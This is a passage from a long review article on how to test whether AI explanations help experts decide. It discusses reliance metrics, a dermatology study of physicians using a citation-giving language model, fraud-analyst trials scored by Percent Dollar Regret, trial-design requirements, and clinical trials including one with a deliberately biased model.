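| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A researcher who ran only the simulation experiment would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally informative and that people preferred the similar meals. But when people made decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredients more, yet caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The main results held when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments.

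The 64% is also a poor score, because participants in the simulation experiment could see the meal's true fat content. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would answer correctly would have matched it about 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differed because simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. Their third study fits this theory: 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the simulation experiment. Talking through their reasoning may have made them pay more attention. If so, doctors who are asked to think aloud in a study may use explanations more carefully than they would in a clinic.

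A comparison of two kinds of explanation on one task can't show how often simulation misleads researchers. Simulation can still help researchers find explanations that nobody understands, or test a tool meant to help engineers predict a model's behaviour.

Studies need to observe how much people rely on a system, because people's own reports are only a rough guide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The correlation between their answers and how often they used the explanations was lower, at 0.26.

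### Comparing answers before and after advice

Watching people make decisions isn't enough if researchers record only the final answer. A doctor who gives the same correct diagnosis as a model may have taken its advice or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain, nobody can tell in such cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it. That leaves four outcomes:

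| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Adopts correct advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resists wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

relative AI reliance = times the person adopted correct advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

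relative self-reliance = times the person resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Someone who always knew whether to believe the AI or herself would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always copied the AI would also score 100% on relative AI reliance, but 0% on relative self-reliance.

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. These participants adopted 38.9% of correct advice, compared with 29.6% for those without explanations, and resisted 69.5% of wrong advice, compared with 71.9%. The researchers argue that people didn't simply follow the AI more often, because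 resistance didn't fall significantly. But the margin of error on the change in resistance is about 8 points either way, so resistance could have fallen by 10 points, slightly more than adoption rose.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off. People whose explanations included examples adopted correct advice more often than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. In the experiment on meals, where examples helped people catch mistakes, the comparison was with a list of ingredients. People may therefore catch more mistakes with examples than with a list, but fewer than with no explanation.

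The rates can mislead when people differ in skill. A senior dermatologist makes few mistakes, probably on the hardest cases, where she may have good reason to doubt the advice. She may therefore adopt correct advice less often than a junior colleague without using the tool any worse.

A before-and-after trial may also improve the behaviour it measures. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people performed best when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A tool that shows its advice immediately might therefore do worse in a clinic than in the trial.

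Most of the evidence on these behaviours comes from people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and classed the participants as novices in 20 of them.

### Doctors who saw citations

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the two rates in doctors. They built CORA, a system that searches medical texts, answers questions with a large language model, and cites the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their first answer.

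The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 171 cases, the physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right. They adopted its answer in 110 of these, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. In another 48 cases, the physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong. They kept their answer in 31 of these, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

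These rates don't cover every harmful change, because they only count cases where CORA disagreed with the physician's initial answer. The physicians gave up 23 right answers in total, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. In the other six cases, CORA must have agreed with the right answer they gave up.

The results look very different once the decisions are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

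| | Saw a supportive citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more willing to change their answer when a citation seemed to support CORA, whether CORA was right or wrong. This was often sensible, because CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. When CORA was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

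The study can't show that the citations caused those 15 mistakes, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who was unsure of her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. Some of the cells are also very small. With 23 cases, the true rate of resistance could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

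The cause of the overall improvement is unclear too. No group saw CORA's answer without citations, and none reconsidered its own answers without CORA, so the improvement could have come from CORA's answers, the citations, a second look at the question, or some mixture. The task also made physicians judge every citation, which a busy doctor might not do.

Chanda and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently. For example, some physicians would see a wrong answer with a cited passage that matches the topic but doesn't support the answer, and others would see the same wrong answer with no citation. If the first group abandoned more of their own correct answers, the citation would be the cause.

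### Following advice more often without judging it better

An explanation can raise accuracy without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose a model's advice is right in 75 of 100 yes/no cases, and a loan officer follows it 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. She gets 52.5 cases right by following good advice and 7.5 by rejecting bad advice, or 60 in total. A new explanation leads her to follow the advice 90% of the time, still whether or not it is right. She now gets 67.5 + 2.5 = 70 cases right.

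Her accuracy has risen by 10 points, but she catches fewer mistakes, accepting 22.5 of the 25 wrong recommendations instead of 17.5. If the model were right only 40% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower her accuracy from 46% to 42%.

Adherence is how often a person follows advice, and discrimination is how well she tells right advice from wrong. Discrimination can be measured simply by subtracting the share of wrong advice she follows from the share of right advice she follows. A colleague of the loan officer who follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice also follows 70% of the advice overall, but he gets 75 of 100 cases right, 60 by following right advice and 15 by rejecting wrong advice. His gap is 40 points, while the loan officer's is zero both before and after the new explanation.

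Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern among 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system gave an overall verdict on each car based on its photographs and technical details, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the technical details alone. Half of the participants who saw the separate verdicts, and half of those who didn't, also received written explanations.

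| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap, in points | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

People who saw everything decided correctly about 5 points more often than people who saw only the overall verdict, but the gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice was only about 1 point wider. Most of the improvement came from following a fairly accurate system more often. Every group would have made more correct decisions by following it every time.

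Showing people the separate verdicts made almost no difference when the verdicts disagreed. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

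This doesn't prove that the explanations had no effect on discrimination. The system was wrong about only 16 of the 64 cars in the study, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. The participants weren't professional car dealers or appraisers, and they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

The physicians who used CORA did discriminate. When they and CORA gave different answers and one of them was right, they followed CORA in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and 35.4% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 29 points. But when they saw a supportive citation, they followed it in 76.9% and 65.2% of such cases, a gap of only 12 points. (These gaps aren't comparable with the ones for used cars. Mishra and colleagues didn't record a first answer, so their figures include many cases where people would have agreed with the system anyway.)

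### Comparing people with the best use of the same information

Even good discrimination may fall short of what was possible, or there may have been little room to improve. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people's scores with those of an imaginary decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right given all three.

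Suppose a fraud analyst and a model disagree about 100 payments, 60 made online and 40 in shops. For each payment, either the analyst or the model is right.

| | Online | In shops |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 48 | 12 |
| Analyst is right | 12 | 28 |
| Analyst follows the model | 50 | 20 |

Always following the model would give 60 right decisions, and always following the analyst would give 40. Guo and colleagues call the better score, 60, the rational baseline. If the only useful clue is where the payment took place, the ideal decision-maker follows the model for online payments and the analyst for payments in shops. She gets 48 + 28 = 76 right, and this score is the rational benchmark. By working together, the analyst and the model can therefore get at most 16 more payments right than the baseline.

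The real analyst follows the model 70 times but can't tell which online or shop payments it got wrong. On average she gets 62 payments right, 42 online and 20 in shops, which is slightly better than the model alone but 14 short of the benchmark.

Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall into two parts. They first calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if she also had to follow the model exactly 70 times. She would follow it on all 60 online payments and 10 of the shop payments, and get 72 right. The drop from 76 to 72 is the reliance loss, caused by following the model too often. The drop from 72 to 62 is the discrimination loss, caused by following it on the wrong payments. (The paper divides both by the possible gain, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 and 10/16 = 0.625.) A general warning to trust the model less could help the analyst get at most four more payments right. She would gain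 more from learning that the model does badly on shop payments.

They applied this method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the Law School Admission Test with AI advice. Explanations hadn't improved performance, and the original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. The main problem was that they followed it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see when the AI is likely to be right, rather than just describe how it decides, as LIME and SHAP do.

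The measured discrimination loss depends on how well researchers can estimate the benchmark. Each law school question is unique, so the data contain no other instances of it from which to estimate how likely the AI is to be right. The main analysis therefore lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the results themselves, which in effect tells her who was right. No person could match that, so the analysis overstates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they report that the results supported their conclusions.

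They also reanalysed Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having the participants' answers as well as the AI's. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing that people and the AI do better together than the AI alone, whatever explanations the participants saw.

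By the same kind of comparison, the physicians arguably relied on CORA too little overall, although the paper's title warns of "false reliance". In the 219 cases where CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right 171 times, and the physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times. Even when the physicians saw no supportive citation, CORA was right in 50 of these cases and the physician in 25. The physicians resisted 92% of the wrong advice in those cases, but they also rejected 33 correct answers. Over all 736 decisions, copying CORA would have given an accuracy of 87.5% instead of 82.6%.

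That conclusion assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a right answer as more dangerous than failing to correct a wrong one. If physicians had always copied CORA, they would have corrected 171 wrong answers and abandoned 48 right ones. They actually corrected 110 and abandoned 23. Copying would therefore be worse only if abandoning a right answer counted more than about two and a half times as much as correcting a wrong one. It's hard to see why it should, since a patient with the wrong diagnosis is just as badly off whether the doctor was wrong from the start or abandoned a right answer. There is a better reason to weigh mistakes by type, because a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Guo and colleagues' method lets researchers score the two differently.

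Researchers can also use an ideal decision-maker before they recruit anyone. Jessica Hullman, who worked with Guo on the framework, complains in her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the field has never properly established what an explanation is supposed to do. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes starting from a specific decision and calculating the most that an explanation could improve it. The calculation compares an ideal decision-maker who sees everything in the file with one who knows only how common each outcome is.

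Suppose 80% of a bank's applicants repay their loans, so approving everyone is right 80% of the time. If the best possible decisions based on the files would be right 82% of the time, no explanation drawn from those files can improve on approving everyone by more than 2 points. The bank could skip the trial and look for better data. If the best possible accuracy were 95%, an explanation might help a lot, but only a trial with loan officers can show whether it does.

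This limit applies to explanations such as feature attributions, which software calculates from the file and the model. The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from them because she already makes perfect use of the file, but a real loan officer may need help seeing what matters. A citation can overcome the limit by adding information from outside the file. For example, a doctor may learn from a treatment guideline about a drug interaction that she could not have found in the patient's record.

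## Designing a trial that isolates the effect of an explanation

To test whether an explanation helps experts decide better, researchers have to compare experts who see the model's score and the explanation with experts who see only the score. Few trials with real experts have done this. If a trial instead compares experts who see both with experts working alone, any improvement might come entirely from the score.

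### Why a trial needs a score-only arm

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested Prescience, a system that estimates a patient's risk of hypoxaemia (too little oxygen in the blood) and shows which factors raise or lower that risk. Five anaesthesiologists looked at recorded data from real operations. In some tasks they estimated the risk of hypoxaemia at any point in an operation about to start, and in others the risk within the next five minutes. Each had Prescience's help with about half the tasks.

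The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Before the operation | During the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience's risk estimate and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
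| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with Prescience, but the trial had no group, or arm, in which doctors saw the risk estimate without the explanation. If such an arm had scored 0.70 before the operation, the explanation would account for 0.06 of the improvement. If it had scored 0.80, the explanation would have lowered the doctors' score. Either is possible, since a doctor who copied Prescience's estimates would have scored 0.83. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, so the explanations evidently didn't help them improve on the model.

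Attributions of this kind have since become common in the field. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP is now the field's dominant explanation method, but that no standard framework exists for evaluating explanations.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind. Every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind is better than none. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a system that writes rationales for fraud reviews, and lists the lack of a formal study with fraud analysts as a limitation.

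Researchers can also compare a person's decisions on the same case before and after an explanation. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), participants could see the AI's prediction and make a first guess before they saw the explanation. This design needs fewer people, but some of the improvement could come from looking at the case again, as with the physicians who used CORA. A careful version would also include people who look twice without getting an explanation.

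### Four requirements

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, set out what a trial needs before it can show that an explanation is useful in practice:

1. **A real task**, with results measured by what the organisation is trying to achieve.
2. **Real data** from the place where people will use the model.
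3. **Real users**, who do the task as their job.
4. **Sound inference**, which means the right comparison arms, enough cases and suitable statistics.

These requirements build on *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020), which criticizes most proposed methods for using benchmark problems with no clear use or intended user. The Prescience study nearly meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth. Meeting some requirements also makes others harder to meet, because real experts are scarce and the events they look for are often rare, so collecting enough cases is difficult.

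### The first fraud trial

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that included a score-only arm, in which analysts saw the model's score without an explanation. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer, using the retailer's own fraud model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In normal use, the system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest.

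The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details and the model's score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method made for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest contributions to the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. All three methods used the same layout, so analysts couldn't favour one for its design.

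| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Good payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

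The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When explanations were added, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher than with the score alone, but still lower than with neither score nor explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this partial recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Combining the three explainers gives a gain of about 7 points over the score alone, with a margin of error of about 8. The explanations may have restored some of the lost accuracy, but the trial doesn't establish that they did.

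Half of the payments in the trial were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see, and this affects which arm looks best. If only 15% had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and declined the same share of good payments, accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP. SHAP would then have beaten data only. In practice the analysts might also have behaved differently, since people who expect fraud to be rare may hesitate to decline a payment.

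### What the second trial changed

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the researchers from the first trial, went back to the same retailer, model and three analysts, with payments the analysts had not seen before. They tested the same explanation methods but made the trial more like the analysts' real work:

- **Fraud rate.** 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the actual rate among those that analysts review.
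- **Escalation.** Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. In the first trial they could only approve or decline.
- **Sample size.** Each arm had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- **Placebo explanations.** One arm showed inputs picked at random from those the model used. Another showed obviously useless facts, such as the last two digits of the computer's IP address or the seconds on the payment's timestamp.
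- **Cost of mistakes.** The main measure was money lost through wrong decisions.

The two placebo arms test different things. A random explanation looks plausible, because most of the model's inputs are related to fraud, but it doesn't reflect what drove the score. An irrelevant explanation doesn't look plausible. If analysts improved as much with a random explanation as with a SHAP explanation, the improvement could not have come from the information SHAP provides about the model, but it might have come from, for example, looking at the payment more carefully.

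The placebo arms also control for expectations, which can change how people perform. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people did a task faster and better when they believed a fake AI system was helping them. This happened even when the researchers had told them the system would perform poorly.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, but a shop loses more by approving a stolen card for a television than by declining a good customer's card for a T-shirt. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore defined Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

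PDR = [(β + δλ) × value of good payments declined + α × value of frauds approved] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all good payments].

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- λ = 3 is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current one.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that declining a good payment loses the sale. The customer may just use another card.
- δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
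- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of the payment. It covers the lost goods, card processors' charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Approving a good $100 payment is therefore worth $400 ($100 now and $300 later). Declining it costs 100 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) = $80. Approving a $100 fraud costs $300.

The published paper and Amarasinghe and colleagues' 2022 preprint both give α as −3, but α has to be +3 because the formula adds the cost of missed fraud. With −3, each missed fraud would count as a gain. The minus sign would make sense in a revenue calculation, where a missed fraud subtracts three times its value. The reported results also fit +3, since −3 would have given negative regret in every arm if frauds and good payments had similar values.

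Suppose two analysts each review 20 payments of $100, three of them fraudulent. The 17 good payments are worth $6,800 in all.

| | Good payments declined | Frauds approved | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 2 | 1 | 85% | $460 | 6.8% |
| Second analyst | 0 | 3 | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

The second analyst approved everything. She was as accurate as her colleague, but she cost the shop almost twice as much. If α were −3, she would appear better.

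Some of these values are rough. The researchers based λ on how often customers came back, and α and δ on conversations with the analysts. They couldn't tell from the data how often a declined customer completes the purchase another way, so they assumed half the time. They also tried other values, including α from 1 to 6 and λ from 0 to 5, and found no significant difference in regret between arms with any combination. PDR measures only the shop's losses, so a customer's embarrassment at having a card wrongly refused counts only if the shop loses business.

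### What the second trial found

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 s |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |
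| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 s |

The score made the analysts 28 seconds faster and raised their accuracy by nearly 6 points, but regret hardly changed. They declined fewer good payments, but declining a good payment costs less than missing fraud, and they caught about as much fraud as before.

Decision times include a ten-minute penalty for each payment escalated to a senior colleague. The analysts escalated 5.9% of payments with data only and 2.2% with the score, and this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

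Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or the share of payments escalated, but it slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter. Regret was about as low with random explanations as with any real explainer, so the content of the explanations doesn't seem to have helped.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure of performance in this trial. The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret, although the differences in regret could be due to chance. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm.

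The explanations did make the analysts more confident. According to the preprint, they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, which the same analysts had liked least in the first trial. With placebo explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much worse. They could apparently tell good explanations from bad ones, but their decisions were no better with the good ones.

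### Why the two trials may differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one and argue that small changes in design can change a trial's result. The two trials differ less on explanations than this suggests, since neither found a significant improvement in accuracy over the score alone. They differ more clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first trial and raised it by nearly 6 in the second.

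The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible. The new measure can't be the whole reason, because the accuracy results also differed. The fraud rate may have mattered, because a score or an explanation that makes analysts approve more payments raises accuracy more when fraud is rare. The analysts had also gained experience from the first trial, and chance may have contributed, because the first score-only arm had only 200 payments.

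### Three analysts, in a fixed order

The second trial covered 3,500 decisions, but only three analysts made them. The researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts, which guards against one unusually slow person distorting the averages. They still learned very little about how a fourth analyst would respond. They note that no other analysts were available for this retailer's system, so the result is more informative about this retailer than about fraud analysts in general.

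The order of the arms is another problem. The analysts worked first with data only, then with the score, and then with the explanations. SHAP came first among the explanation arms, and the two placebo arms came last, mixed together. People usually get faster with practice, which may explain part of the time the analysts saved when the score appeared. Practice can't easily explain why explanations then slowed them down, though an unfamiliar panel on the screen might. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have been slower than random explanations because the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

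Practice also seems unlikely to explain the rise in confidence. If analysts had become more confident over time, their confidence should have been highest in the placebo arms, which came last, but it fell there. The contrast with the better explanations they had just seen may have contributed to that fall.

The first trial used the same sequence of stages, so the fall and recovery in accuracy might partly reflect analysts getting used to the score. Jesus and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't control the difficulty of the payments in each arm.

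### Too few frauds to rule out an effect

With 500 payments per arm and a 15% fraud rate, each arm of the trial contained only about 75 fraudulent payments. The analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and 38% when they also had SHAP, a difference with a margin of error of about 16 points. SHAP could therefore have made them miss far more fraud or helped them catch about 5 points more. For accuracy, the difference between two arms has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the trial could also have failed to detect a modest improvement.

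This is partly a result of keeping the task realistic. If half the payments had been fraudulent, each arm would have contained 250 frauds, but the analysts' task would have been less realistic. The researchers also divided their 3,500 payments among seven arms. With only three, each arm would have contained about 175 frauds.

The preprint reports statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, only for decision times. It was nearly 70% for the slowdown with explanations. The researchers used a significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%, which makes false positives more common.

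To show that an explanation makes no useful difference, researchers need to decide the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the real effect is probably smaller. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, with language models standing in for human readers. They treated changes in accuracy of up to roughly 5 percentage points as negligible, and required a 95% probability that the effect was within that range. In one comparison that found no significant difference, the probability was only about 35%, so they could not conclude that the explanation had no effect. The same caution applies to the fraud trial.

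Many studies in the field are weaker than either fraud trial. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, and only six of them acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites a survey by Peters and colleagues of 220 user studies, most of which did not justify their sample size. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed studies of saliency maps and found that almost half reported no statistical analysis.

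### A procedure for a stronger trial

A bank or hospital that wanted to test an explanation could proceed as follows:

1. Before the trial, set a cost for each kind of mistake and for the experts' time. Decide how large an improvement would justify using the explanation.
2. Use past cases with known outcomes, at the rate at which they normally occur, and let the experts do everything they can do at work, including asking for a second opinion.
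3. Recruit experts who do the job, and as many as possible. Let them practise with every version of the screen first.
4. Compare three arms: the score alone, the score with the explanation, and the score with a placebo explanation. Add a data-only arm only if it is also unclear whether the model helps.
5. Give each expert the arms in a different random order. Assign cases to arms at random too, so that each case appears with an explanation for some experts and without one for others. No expert should see the same case twice.
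6. Calculate the sample size from the rarest outcome that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of fraud caught, each arm needs about 385 frauds. At a fraud rate of 15%, that is nearly 2,600 payments, or about 14 hours of work per arm for each of three analysts at a minute per payment.
7. Allow for differences between experts and between cases in the analysis, and report the range of effects that the data leave plausible. Conclude that the explanation is useless only if that whole range falls below the improvement chosen in step 1.

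## What trials with doctors have found

The two fraud trials used the same three analysts. Medical trials have recruited up to several hundred clinicians, and some include a group that sees the model's score without an explanation, so they give a better idea of what an explanation adds to a model's advice.

### A deliberately biased model

The largest of these trials tested whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each participant read nine vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

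Two of the vignettes came without any AI advice, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. In most of the others, clinicians saw estimates from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased version gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the estimates and 231 to see the estimates alone. The explanations were heat maps on the patient's chest X-ray.

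| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, estimates only | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, estimates only | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

This design isolates the effect of the explanation. With the biased model, the heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The true effect could be zero or as much as 7 points, which would still leave more than a third of the harm. With the standard model, the heat maps' advantage of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

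Clinicians could have used the heat maps to spot a biased model, since its maps tended to highlight parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the diagnosis. But they had to notice this, infer that the model was unreliable, and set aside an estimate they had already seen. Most participants were not radiologists, who might have done better. They were also reading vignettes, so their mistakes could not harm patients.

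### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), published a few weeks earlier, reports a trial on treatment instead of diagnosis. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. After four practice cases, each doctor worked through 12 more under four conditions: patient data only, the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation.

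The researchers measured how far doctors' doses moved from those chosen for the same patient with no extra information.

| Extra information | Shift in fluid, ml per hour | Shift in vasopressor, mcg per kg per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation influenced doctors about as much without an explanation as with one. The recommendation's influence is also smaller than it looks in the table. The shifts count changes in either direction, and two groups of doctors never choose exactly the same doses, so the shifts would be above zero even if everybody ignored the extra information. The shift of 70 ml when doctors were shown other doctors' doses was not statistically significant.

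Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the trial measured influence on doctors, not whether treatment improved. An explanation might have helped doctors accept good recommendations and reject bad ones without changing the average shift.

The explanation also contained little information. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five features on which a patient was closest to the group's average. This gave doctors some idea of why the patient was in the group, but not of why patients in that group should get more fluid. Several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible. On average, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the AI's recommendations more closely.

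### Heat maps on scans

A trial with neurosurgeons shows how easily the benefit of a prediction can be mistaken for the benefit of an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions, one after another.

| What neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
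|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and saliency map | 88.5% |

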